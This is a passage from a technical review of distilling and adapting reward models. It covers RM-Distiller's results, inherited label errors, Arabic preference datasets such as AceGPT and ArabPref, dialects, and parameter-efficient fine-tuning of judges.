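Better original pairs helped more with this problem. A separate experiment used the answer pairs and labels that came with the preference dataset, keeping only pairs where the teacher agreed with the label. Ordinary training on these pairs gave 43.2% on the hard pairs and 71.3% on Chat-Hard, though the model's overall RewardBench average was only 73.8%. A team that has carefully constructed pairs should therefore not replace them with sampled answers just because a teacher can label the samples.

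### The run with 1,000 instructions

The advantage over ordinary distillation was largest when Zhou and colleagues reduced the training set to 1,000 instructions.

| Teacher and method | RewardBench, 10,000 instructions | RewardBench, 1,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary distillation | 70.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o, RM-Distiller | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, ordinary distillation | 71.8% | 64.6% |
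| Qwen3-14B, RM-Distiller | 80.2% | 76.4% |

With GPT-4o as the teacher, cutting the data by 90%, to 1,000 instructions, left ordinary distillation no better than guessing but lowered RM-Distiller's score by only 3.4 points. The researchers measured this on general English benchmarks, which resemble both the training prompts and much of what the base model already knew. Their one experiment in adapting a student to a new language, Arabic, used 10,000 instructions. The 1,000-instruction run therefore does not show how well the method would adapt a reward model using 1,000 questions about Amharic or cardiology.

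The baseline may also have failed partly because it received too few training updates. The published settings specify one pass through the data in batches of 16. If these settings also applied to ordinary distillation, its untrained scoring layer received only about 63 updates from 1,000 pairs. RM-Distiller's edited pairs could have allowed up to twice as many. Training the baseline for several passes would show how much of the 26-point difference comes from better supervision rather than longer training.

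### What remains of the length bias

EvalBiasBench is a small test set of answer pairs in which a superficial feature favours the worse answer. The percentages imply that it has about 80 pairs, about 17 of which test a preference for length.

| Reward model or judge | All pairs | Length pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.0% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 44.4% | 20.6% |
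| Student of GPT-4o, ordinary distillation | 30.0% | 5.9% |
| Student of GPT-4o, RM-Distiller | 57.5% | 17.7% |
| Student of Qwen3-14B, ordinary distillation | 47.5% | 11.8% |
| Student of Qwen3-14B, RM-Distiller | 63.8% | 29.4% |

Ordinary distillation from GPT-4o made the small model worse than it was as an untrained judge. RM-Distiller avoided this overall, but its students still chose the longer, worse answer in most of the length pairs. The teachers did no better than guessing on these pairs, so the students were unlikely to learn from them how to do well. Training on the original pairs, which remain in the dataset, may also reinforce a preference for longer answers. Training on the edited pairs alone would test this, but Zhou and colleagues do not report doing so.

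A student can outperform its teacher. On IFBench, which tests whether a judge detects that an answer has broken an instruction, GPT-4o's student scored 57.9%, compared with 50.8% for GPT-4o, and Qwen3-14B's student scored 57.7%, compared with 54.2% for Qwen3-14B.

### Training a policy with the distilled reward

Zhou and colleagues also used the reward models to train a policy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on example conversations and then applied three reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DAPO) to prompts from two datasets. The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 8.9%.

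| Prompts and algorithm | Reward from ordinary distillation | Reward from RM-Distiller |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 14.3% | 16.9% |
| HH-RLHF, GRPO | 17.9% | 20.1% |
| HH-RLHF, DAPO | 18.3% | 20.5% |
| ShareGPT, PPO | 13.8% | 16.2% |
| ShareGPT, GRPO | 17.9% | 19.9% |
| ShareGPT, DAPO | 17.5% | 20.2% |

Policies trained with RM-Distiller's reward scored about 2 to 3 points higher in all six comparisons. The gain is smaller than the nine-point gap between the two reward models on RewardBench might suggest, and smaller than the difference between PPO and the other algorithms. Longer answers do not explain the gain, because these policies wrote shorter answers in three of the six comparisons.

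However, GPT-4o was both the reward model's teacher and the judge of the finished policies. A policy that had learned GPT-4o's preferences would score well on this test whether or not people shared them. In a separate experiment in online customer service, five human experts rated answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5. The original policy averaged 3.1, the one trained with ordinary distillation 3.4, and the one trained with RM-Distiller 3.5. The last difference is only a tenth of a point, though Zhou and colleagues call it a large margin. They also reused their general reward models, so the experiment tests zero-shot transfer to customer service rather than adaptation to it.

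### When editing is easier than judging

Asking the teacher to edit answers may give better labels than asking it to choose between them, because each edit corrects a known fault. The best evidence comes from mathematics tutoring, where a good answer helps a pupil find a mistake without giving away the solution. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) first tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges of tutors' replies. The models agreed with human preferences on only 58% to 66% of 337 pairs, even though some prompts included detailed guidelines.

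The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 edit replies, adapting CLAIR, an earlier method in which a stronger model makes minimal improvements to a weaker model's answer. Claude changed one aspect of a reply at a time, making weak replies better, for example by locating the pupil's mistake, and good replies worse. Two annotators checked samples of the new pairs and agreed with the intended order in 97% and 92% of cases.

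The same model was therefore mediocre at judging replies but reliable at editing them. The two sets of figures are not fully comparable, because a pair with a planted fault is often easier to judge than two ordinary replies. But planting faults is useful because it lets the researchers choose the difference that the student has to learn, as long as somebody has worked out which differences matter. Here, four annotators compared replies and agreed on a list of priorities. They had degrees in computer science or language processing, so teachers might have ranked the priorities differently.

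A classifier with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 11,346 of these synthetic pairs, agreed with people on 69% of 414 test pairs, compared with 64% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier. Combining one group of edited pairs with 2,979 pairs derived from existing human ratings raised the small model's score to 74%. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Petukhova and Kochmar tried several combinations on the same test and the two larger base models reached only 70%. Still, the result shows that edits can produce a competitive specialised model from little human data in a field where the teacher's direct judgments are poor.

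Google DeepMind's Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe, also changes one quality at a time. It adds pairs that teach the student what to ignore. The researchers take two answers to one question and attach them to an unrelated question, so that both are equally useless. The student then learns to give them the same score:

tie loss = −½ × (ln P + ln(1 − P))

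P is the probability that one answer beats the other, and the loss is lowest when P is 0.5. The student learns that length or headings alone should not earn a higher score, without being given a list of undesirable features.

A Bradley-Terry classifier built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on a large general dataset averaged 85.5% on RewardBench with Crome and 79.1% without it. Most of the improvement was in safety and reasoning. RM-Distiller keeps the edited pairs that the teacher rates as very different, while Crome follows a nearly opposite rule and keeps those on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain. No study has compared the two rules on the same small dataset.

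Another way round unreliable judging is to compare the teacher's answers with one another. In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the teacher solve each problem several times. If at least about 70% of the attempts give the same final answer, they treat that answer as correct and use it to label the student's attempts. This method suits arithmetic or multiple-choice questions in medicine, but not advice or stories, which have no single final answer. It also fails if the teacher makes the same mistake every time.

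### Errors the student inherits

All these methods need a teacher that is competent in the target language or domain, and editing requires more competence than judging. To edit an answer in Tigrinya, the teacher has to write good Tigrinya. If its edit introduces a grammatical error, the student will learn to prefer the faulty sentence. The results of Burkert and colleagues' grammar test show that this is a realistic risk.

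*HuluOPD* (2026) measures inherited error in medicine. It distils five specialist models into small models that answer medical questions, without using any correct answers. On questions that both teacher and student got wrong, distillation raised the share on which the student chose the same wrong option as the teacher from 55% to 72% for one student and from 44% to 65% for another. Overall, the students still gained roughly ten times as much as they lost. They gained about 0.6 to 0.7 points for each point by which the teacher was ahead of their base model, and nothing where the teacher was not ahead. These students answered questions instead of scoring answers, but the last finding suggests that distilling a reward model may help little in a language where the teacher is barely better than the student.

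Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. Suppose that 90% of experts prefer answer A to answer B, and that a teacher reverses 20% of labels at random. The labels will still favour A 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the student can learn the right order from enough examples. But if the teacher consistently prefers an outdated treatment, more labels will only reinforce the wrong order. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about human raters. Even a bias that moves the probability of preferring one kind of answer from 0.50 to 0.53 gives that kind a constant advantage, which a policy can exploit.

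Random labelling errors still weaken a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for a small classifier, and swapping about 33% halved it for a larger one. By comparison, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 6.1% of the labels are wrong in UltraFeedback, a general English dataset labelled by a language model. The rate could be much higher in a language or field that the labelling model handles less well.

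Even on general data, a teacher's labels may add little to a reward model that is already good. Liu and colleagues started from a classifier with an average score of 71.0 and added more preference pairs. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone improved the score by 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had labelled raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the models without them. A few hundred expert labels could be used inexpensively in this way.

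However, human judgment alone was not enough. In a related test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the classifier by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for annotators who could also consult guidelines, search engines and language models.

### Choosing a teacher and correcting its labels

A general benchmark may not identify the best teacher. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) compared ten models as sources of synthetic training text in six languages. Neither a model's size nor its average score on multilingual benchmarks, including M-RewardBench, significantly predicted how much its student models learned. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and writing training text is a different task from judging answers. But the result is a good reason to try two or three teachers on a small sample before labelling everything with one.

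Adapting the teacher to the target language first may also help. *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) distilled older, smaller language models for languages including Maltese and Swahili. In every case, the best student came from a teacher with extra training in the target language, rather than the original multilingual teacher. Nobody has repeated this comparison with reward models, and for many languages it would require more text than a small project has.

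The student's base model is another source of error. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers controlled for the source and amount of preference data, so even a perfect teacher might not remove them.

A team can also use a few expert labels to correct the teacher's labels statistically. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, apply this to datasets that label single answers as good or bad. A small model estimates two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a good answer like this one gets a "bad" label, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets a "good" label. It learns these rates by matching the noisy examples to similar examples with trusted labels. When the noisy label is "good", the reward model then trains on:

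corrected loss = ((1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad) ÷ (1 − μ − ν)

With μ at 0.1 and ν at 0.2, this is about 1.14 times the loss for a good answer minus 0.14 times the loss for a bad one. A matching formula covers "bad" labels. If the estimated rates are right, the errors cancel on average.

Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels clean and corrupted the rest. They measured how much of the variation in the true labels the reward model explained, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average. The correction raised this from −0.19 to 0.34 on a helpfulness dataset and from 0.65 to 0.80 on a safety dataset. Using a single error rate for all answers raised it only to 0.10 and 0.69, so it helps to account for some kinds of answer having more label errors than others.

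For a targeted dataset of 10,000 examples, 5% would be 500 expert labels. The researchers simulated errors by flipping labels at random, with probabilities that varied from answer to answer. This is an easier case than a teacher that misunderstands a dialect or a drug. The formula works only if μ and ν add up to less than 1. A teacher that gets nearly every question of some type backwards breaks this condition, and the expert labels can reveal the problem only if they include enough questions of that type.

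## The Arabic experiments and what they show

Two projects have trained Arabic reward models on labels from a stronger language model. AceGPT (2023) tried to capture what Arabic speakers consider appropriate, while RM-Distiller's Arabic experiment (2026) compared a small specialist with larger generalists. That experiment probably used AceGPT's data, so its results depend partly on how AceGPT's developers built their dataset.

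### AceGPT's reward model

AceGPT is a family of Arabic chat models based on Meta's Llama 2. *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argues that models trained on translated English data tend to give Arabic speakers Western names, places and values. One of its examples asks whether a woman is forbidden to confess her love to a man. When asked in English, GPT-4 said no, because social norms have changed. When asked in Arabic, it said that Islam does not necessarily forbid this, but that she should do it decently, perhaps through her family. The researchers wanted a reward model that would share native speakers' preferences in such cases, where the best answer may depend on the reader's culture.

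Huang, Yu and colleagues took about 40,000 Arabic questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site, and sampled pairs of answers from their own 7-billion-parameter model. They then had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each pair, instructing it to look for answers that were relevant, accurate, helpful and detailed enough, and that followed Arab culture, customs, beliefs and laws. GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first about 80% of the time. They therefore ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and kept only the 12,000 pairs for which GPT-4 chose the same answer both times.

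Surviving the swap is weaker evidence of a good label than it seems. Suppose a judge ignored the content and simply picked the first answer 80% of the time at random. It would still choose the same answer in both orders in 32% of cases:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

About 30% of AceGPT's pairs survived. But a judge that clearly prefers one answer in 30% of pairs and picks the first answer in the rest would also produce this result. Such a judge would choose the first answer 85% of the time, which is close to the observed figure.

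Comparing GPT-4's evaluations with human ones helps to decide between these explanations. On 800 examples, the two had a correlation of 0.84, whereas random labels would have had a correlation near zero. If GPT-4 and the humans were each choosing between two answers, and chose each position equally often, 0.84 would mean that they agreed on 92% of pairs. This is much higher than the 63% agreement between annotators on HH-RLHF, probably in part because the swap removed most of the close calls.

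The researchers built AceGPT's reward model by fine-tuning Ziya, an existing general reward model with 7 billion parameters, on the 12,000 Arabic pairs and 12,000 English pairs with human labels. They included the English pairs to help the model generalise and to stop it from simply learning GPT-4's preferences.

Huang, Yu and colleagues tested the reward model's knowledge of Arab culture with ACVA, a set of more than 8,000 true and false statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model scored each statement as an answer to a request for a fact about Arab culture, values and laws. About 68% of the statements with a reward above 1 were true, compared with 45% of those with a negative reward, so the model could distinguish true statements from false ones only weakly. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For example, ACVA labels as true the statement that Arabs bury their dead facing east, towards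 Mecca, which may be correct in Morocco but not in Yemen, where Mecca is to the north.

Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the 7-billion-parameter chat model's F1 score on ACVA from 42.5% to 69.5%, but the 13-billion-parameter model's only from 74.2% to 75.0%. The smaller model probably did not learn much about Arab culture from the reward, because its base model had already scored 68.3% before any chat training when given a few example questions. Three Arabic speakers also compared the larger model's answers to 80 questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. After the training, the larger model lost 26.7% of these comparisons, down from 42.9%, but it also won slightly fewer, so the improvement consisted entirely of extra ties. One speaker judged 74 of the 80 comparisons to be ties, while another judged only 28 to be.

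### The specialist and the five generalists

For their Arabic experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct students with Qwen3-14B as the teacher. They trained one by ordinary distillation and the other with RM-Distiller, in which the teacher also edits answers and the student learns the gaps between the teacher's scores. They then compared both students with five existing reward models on 1,000 Arabic preference pairs.

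| Reward model | Parameters | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, RM-Distiller | 3 billion | 10,000 | 85.4% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM-RB2 | 8 billion | 350,000 | 83.2% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 8 billion | 70,000 | 83.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 8 billion | 40 million | 81.3% |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 100,000 | 76.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-8B-v0.2 | 8 billion | 80,000 | 75.9% |
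| Student, ordinary distillation | 3 billion | 10,000 | 72.2% |

(For Skywork-Reward-V2, 40 million is the size of the original pool, before selection.)

Zhou and colleagues conclude that generalist reward models struggle to cover specific domains, and that RM-Distiller can adapt a reward model to a new domain quickly with little data. The evidence for RM-Distiller as a training method is strong, because it beat ordinary distillation by 13.2 points with the same prompts, teacher and base model.

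The bottom row of the table matters at least as much to a team with a small dataset. The student that learned from 10,000 Arabic prompts by ordinary distillation did worse than every generalist, none of which was specially adapted to Arabic. A team that planned to label pairs with a teacher and train a small classifier in the usual way would have done better to download a generalist.

RM-Distiller also outperformed ordinary distillation in English, scoring 8.4 points higher on RewardBench with the same teacher and student. Most of its 13.2-point gain in Arabic could therefore come from the method's general strengths, such as teaching the student to disregard length and formatting.

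The ranking of the generalist models also suggests this. More training data did not reliably help, and OffsetBias, the model with the least data, tied for the best score. Its developers built its training data to counter superficial biases in judges, which is also one purpose of RM-Distiller's edited answers. Perhaps in many of the Arabic test pairs, the worse answer is long or polished. Comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers would be a simple check.

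### Where the Arabic pairs came from

Zhou and colleagues used a dataset called Arabic-preference-data-RLHF, which is probably AceGPT's preference data. FreedomIntelligence, which published AceGPT, also published this dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The sizes are consistent too, since Zhou and colleagues needed at least 11,000 examples for their 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 separate test pairs, and AceGPT had 12,000 pairs. This is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues do not describe how the pairs were made, and the release list in FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT* (2023) repository does not include preference data.

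If the inference is right, both answers in every test pair came from the same 7-billion-parameter model in 2023, and GPT-4 decided which was better. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5 filter the pairs to make the labels more reliable. This probably removed some bad labels, but also pairs on which the two OpenAI models disagreed. The test therefore measures how well a reward model predicts the shared preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-5, mostly in clear cases. AceGPT's check on 800 examples suggests that Arabic speakers would usually agree with those preferences, but no Arabic speaker labelled this test set.

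The specialist had an advantage over the generalists because its training prompts came from the same collection as the test, so it had trained on thousands of Arabic Quora questions about similar topics. The size of the advantage depends on where the training answers came from. Zhou and colleagues write that they sampled 10,000 "instructions", which suggests that they generated new answers and had Qwen3-14B label them, as in their main experiments. In that case the specialist was never trained on GPT-4's labels, and its 85.4% is more impressive. If they reused the dataset's own answers, the specialist was also trained on answers from the same model that wrote the test answers.

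The teacher's instructions make it less likely that the student won by learning Arab cultural norms. In RM-Distiller, the teacher is instructed to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. AceGPT's prompt listed the same four qualities but also required answers to follow Arab culture, customs, beliefs and laws. RM-Distiller gives no separate prompt for Arabic, though Qwen3-14B may have applied some cultural standards to Arabic questions without being instructed to. A student can do well on this test by learning to recognise a relevant, accurate and detailed answer in Arabic, which is close to what generalists already learn to do in English.

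### How much of the lead could be chance

With 1,000 test pairs, the exact selection of pairs affects each score. The standard error of the difference between two accuracies, p and q, on separate sets of n pairs is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + q × (1 − q) ÷ n)

The standard error of the difference between 85.4% and 83.2% is about 1.6 points. The specialist's 2.2-point lead over the two best generalists is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, and two equally accurate reward models would differ by at least that much in roughly 18% of such tests. Its 4.1-point lead over Skywork-Reward-V2 is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be unusual for two equally accurate models. Its leads over the other two generalists are about 5 standard errors or more, and its lead over the ordinary student is more than 7 standard errors.

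This formula treats the scores as if they came from different sets of pairs, although all the models answered the same 1,000. A better calculation would use only the pairs that exactly one of the two models got right. The specialist got 22 more pairs right than Tulu-3 did. If this was the result of 71 pairs that only the specialist got right and 49 that only Tulu-3 got right, the lead would be 2.0 standard errors:

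(71 − 49) ÷ √(71 + 49) ≈ 2.0

If the two models had instead disagreed on about 265 pairs, as models with unrelated errors would, the figure would be 1.4. Zhou and colleagues report only the totals, so the true figure is uncertain. Neither calculation includes variation between training runs. A student trained on a different 10,000 prompts might well score a point higher or lower.

So the specialist is probably better on this test than three of the five generalists, and perhaps no better than the other two. Matching those two is still useful, because the specialist is less than half their size and costs less to run.

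### Do generalists fail to transfer to Arabic?

A score of 83.2% is far above guessing, so the best generalists' ability largely transferred to Arabic. Measuring how much they lost in the move would require testing them on English pairs of the same difficulty. M-RewardBench comes close to this by translating one set of English pairs. A Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier averaged 88.2% across its 23 language versions.

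A comparison with the teacher, Qwen3-14B, would also help. It judged Arabic answers to produce the student's labels, but Zhou and colleagues do not report its own accuracy on the Arabic test. If it scored 90%, an unadapted general model would be better at judging Arabic answers than the specialist, and the reasons to use the specialist would be speed and cost. A score of 80% would mean that the student had surpassed its teacher, as it did on IFBench.

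The most useful missing comparison is with a generalist reward model fine-tuned on the same 10,000 prompts. AceGPT's developers chose to start from a generalist, and *WorldPM* found that earlier preference training helps most when the target dataset is small. A fine-tuned Skywork or Tulu model could therefore well have beaten 85.4%.

The base models differ too. The student is a Qwen2.5 model, while at least two of the generalists are based on Llama 3 or 3.1, as their names show. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to culturally specific prompts. Without further training, Qwen averaged 3.69 in English and 3.98 in Arabic, while Llama averaged 3.40 and 3.15. Qwen's lead was almost three times as large in Arabic. These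 scores measure how well the models write answers, not how well they evaluate them, but a classifier also depends on its base model's knowledge of the language. Some of the generalists may therefore have scored lower because Llama is weaker in Arabic, rather than because their preference training was general.

### Is Arabic a low-resource language?

Even a clear win for the specialist model in Arabic would be weak evidence about Amharic or Tigrinya, because a base model has far more Arabic text to learn from. *Mind the Gap* (Alkhowaiter, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arabic has more than 400 million native speakers in 22 countries and describes it as the fourth most used language on the internet.

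Reward models also do reasonably well in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. On M-RewardBench, GPT-4 Turbo scored within two points of its 83.5% average in every language, including Arabic.

*Fanar* (2025), the technical report on another Arabic-centred family of models, describes a model trained on about a trillion tokens per pass through the data. Initially 40% of these, or about 400 billion, were Arabic, compared with 19.2 billion Arabic tokens for the 7-billion-parameter AceGPT. Fanar's developers still call Arabic data limited, and planned four passes through the same text to get more out of it.

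Arabic has another difficulty that more text does not entirely remove. Many words combine a root of a few consonants with a pattern of vowels and other letters, but the usual method of dividing text into tokens works best for languages that add endings to words. *Fanar* gives the example of al-Rahman ("the Merciful"), which the usual method splits into an incomplete fragment and the word *min*. The model then has to learn that *min* is unrelated to the meaning here. Fanar's developers changed the method so that tokens never cross the boundaries between a word's meaningful parts, and their models learned faster. The usual method may therefore make a base model less efficient at learning Arabic, though GPT-4 Turbo's score suggests that enough training can overcome the problem.

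Arabic has much less data for training chat models and reward models. Alkhowaiter and colleagues found 366 categorised Arabic datasets of this kind on Hugging Face. Translation made up 42.3% of them and question answering 38.3%. Only eight covered safety and robustness, and fewer than 1% covered cultural alignment. The researchers could not categorise another 341 datasets because they were poorly documented, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher. Still, Arabic is a good example of a language with plenty of text but few labelled judgments. An Arabic reward model can rely on its base model for grammar and general knowledge, so a small dataset can focus on what Arabic speakers want from an answer.

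### Norms that differ between Arab countries

AceGPT's labelling prompt refers to Arab culture as if it were the same everywhere. Huang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on the Arab community as a whole and overlook its sub-groups. For example, whether it is acceptable to bring wine to a dinner can differ between Beirut and Tripoli, but a reward model given only the question and two answers in Modern Standard Arabic has no information about which city the person is in.

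ArabPref, Liang and colleagues' dataset, addresses this by attaching a country to each preference pair. It covers all 22 members of the Arab League and 200 aspects of behaviour, such as business dress and public affection. The preferred answers on alcohol range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya, through drinking only in certain venues in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. Couples can hold hands in public in Lebanon and in Tunisian cities, but the preferred answers for Egypt and Syria advise against it.

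Liang and colleagues collected English descriptions of behaviour from travel blogs, embassies' travel advice and an existing cultural dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned them into pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour. Forty annotators, two or three per country and almost all living in the country they assessed, reviewed the test pairs. They rejected about 15% of the English candidates and agreed with each other on 90.1% of the preference pairs. A second review checked the Arabic translations.

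The dataset has 15,530 training pairs in each language, plus 3,300 English and 2,964 Arabic test pairs. The annotators reviewed the test pairs but apparently not the training pairs, so a similar share of the training pairs may be wrong. The sources also limit what the dataset covers, because travel advice focuses on what foreigners are likely to get wrong. Local reviewers can reject a false claim about their country but cannot add a norm that no travel writer noticed.

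ArabPref would make a better test of cultural transfer than RM-Distiller's Arabic pairs if the examples were chosen carefully. A reward model that always preferred the more conservative behaviour would get many pairs right even if it had learned nothing about individual countries. The most informative pairs would be those whose correct order depends on the country, for example because an answer about alcohol suits Lebanon but not Libya. The dataset's multiple-choice questions partly do this, because some of the wrong options describe behaviour from other Arab countries. Results for single countries will often be imprecise. The sampling error of an 80% score is about 2 points for Egypt, which has 329 Arabic test pairs, but about 7 points for Somalia, which has 31.

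Large general models may already have learned many of these norms. When Liang and colleagues had a language model rate Arabic answers for cultural appropriateness, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.87 out of 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 4.76, compared with 3.13 to 3.89 for three smaller models before training. These ratings would miss any errors that the judge shares with the models it rates. But if they are roughly right, a strong teacher model could label pairs for a particular country, provided its prompt names the country.

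### Dialects

The Arabic in all these preference datasets is mainly or entirely Modern Standard Arabic, but people speak regional dialects in everyday life and often write in them online. Alkhowaiter and colleagues call for dialogue datasets that reflect this. Of the five Arab cultural datasets that Liang and colleagues compare, only PALM explicitly includes dialects, and it contains instructions with example answers rather than preference pairs. ArabPref distinguishes between Egypt and Morocco but uses the same formal Arabic for both.

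AceGPT's results on ALUE, a set of Arabic language tasks, give a rough idea of how difficult dialects are for language models. After fine-tuning on each task, its 13-billion-parameter model scored 94.9% on matching questions by meaning but only 63.3% on identifying dialects, where the best system scored 67.5%. Neighbouring dialects can be hard to tell apart even for Arabic speakers, and a reward model can process a sentence correctly without identifying its exact dialect. The result is therefore a reason to test reward models on dialects, but it doesn't show that they fail on them.

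Such a test should include answers in different varieties of Arabic. If someone asks a question in Egyptian Arabic, a chat model might write some of its answers in Egyptian and others in Modern Standard Arabic. The Cambridge study found that equally bad answers can get very different scores in different languages. If the same is true of dialects, an answer could get the highest score because of its variety of Arabic rather than its content. Best-of-N selection usually avoids this problem because all the answers are in one language, but it would not when the answers are in different varieties. A team could check for the problem by asking Egyptian speakers to write the same answer in both varieties and comparing the scores.

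## Fine-tuning a general judge on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples

A developer with a small dataset might well first try taking a reward model or judge that has already learned general preferences and using the target labels to change it slightly. The Arabic experiment did not include a general model fine-tuned in this way on the same 10,000 prompts, but studies of other tasks, nearly all in English, give an idea of how well the method works.

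Fine-tuning a general judge should make better use of a small set of labels because the judge already ranks most pairs correctly. The two best general judges ranked 83% of the Arabic test pairs correctly. On 1,000 similar training pairs, either would get about 830 right, so training would mainly correct its errors on the other 170. A plain language model with a new scoring layer starts at about 50% and has to learn all of its judging from the same 1,000 labels, including that a good answer should address the question.

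### Training a small set of added weights

A thousand labels are very little evidence for adjusting 8 billion weights. Developers therefore often leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Where the original model uses a matrix of weights W, the adapted model uses:

W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million weights. With the rank r set to 16, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16, so together they have 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as W. The constant α scales the addition. B normally starts at zero, so the judge's verdicts are unchanged when training begins. A team can store a separate adapter for each language or field and use each with the same base model.

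A soft prompt changes even less, because it leaves all the judge's weights fixed and only adds trainable vectors in front of the input. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained 32 of these vectors on 9,615 replies from online shopping chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The soft prompts improved agreement with the human ratings, compared with a short written rubric, for all three criteria on all four base models.

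However, a better prompt sometimes worked about as well as fine-tuning. Janusko and colleagues also gave the untrained judges the full guideline that the annotators had used. For toxicity, this raised Krippendorff's alpha from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.54 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. With the short rubric, Llama had partly applied the scale backwards, since reversing its scores raised alpha to 0.39. The guideline had mixed effects on bias and personalisation. It is still worth trying a full guideline before paying for thousands of labels, because some of the apparent gain from fine-tuning may come from teaching the judge instructions that its prompt left out.

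### Benefits and drawbacks of inherited preferences

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested whether training language models on preference comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia helped when they were later fine-tuned on small datasets for summarisation, common sense and ethics. With 500 pairs from the target dataset, the earlier training clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models benefited less.

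In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues also found that earlier training on forum votes helped most when the target dataset was smallest. The table gives the average difference in accuracy across 18 reward-model tests, calculated from the individual scores.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Pairs | Gain, 7B model | Gain, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
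| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |

These averages are smaller than the gains of over 10% that the researchers highlight, which are relative gains on individual tests. The datasets also differ in content and quality, so size may not explain the whole trend.

One reason for the benefit is that a good generalist has already partly unlearned the preference for long answers before training on the target labels. Unlearning this preference takes many examples. Early in the forum training, the models correctly ranked about 82% of pairs in which the better answer was longer, but only 57% of pairs in which it was shorter. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

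The preferences a judge learned in earlier training hinder fine-tuning when the new annotators want something different. The WorldPM models chose shorter answers as their training on forum data continued, while some of the tests of subjective preference favoured longer ones. More forum data did not improve the models' results on those tests. If cardiologists wanted longer explanations than forum voters do, fine-tuning would use some of their labels to undo the earlier training.

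*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested this more directly by turning each forum ranking of A over B into two easier comparisons, in which A marked "good" beats A marked "bad", and B marked "bad" beats B marked "good". This teaches a model to recognise quality without making it score A above B. After fine-tuning on 500 target pairs, models trained this way were on average 5 points more accurate than models trained on the original rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the difference was 2 points. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned one ranking has to "unscramble" it when the new task ranks answers differently, and an experiment with synthetic data supported this. Most current general judges learn rankings directly, so they may also adapt less well when labels are scarce.

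### GRAM's results with a few thousand summaries

*GRAM* adds a training stage that needs no preference labels. It first trained a Llama model on 400,000 prompts, each with two answers, to write both answers one after the other. This was meant to teach the model how answers to the same prompt can differ. GRAM then trained the model on labelled general data to name the better answer by writing A or B. Leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 3.9 points.

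The second stage also discourages overconfidence, through a technique called label smoothing. Instead of treating the label as certain, the loss gives a small weight, ε, to the possibility that it is wrong:

smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) × ln P − ε × ln(1 − P) = −ln P + ε × score gap

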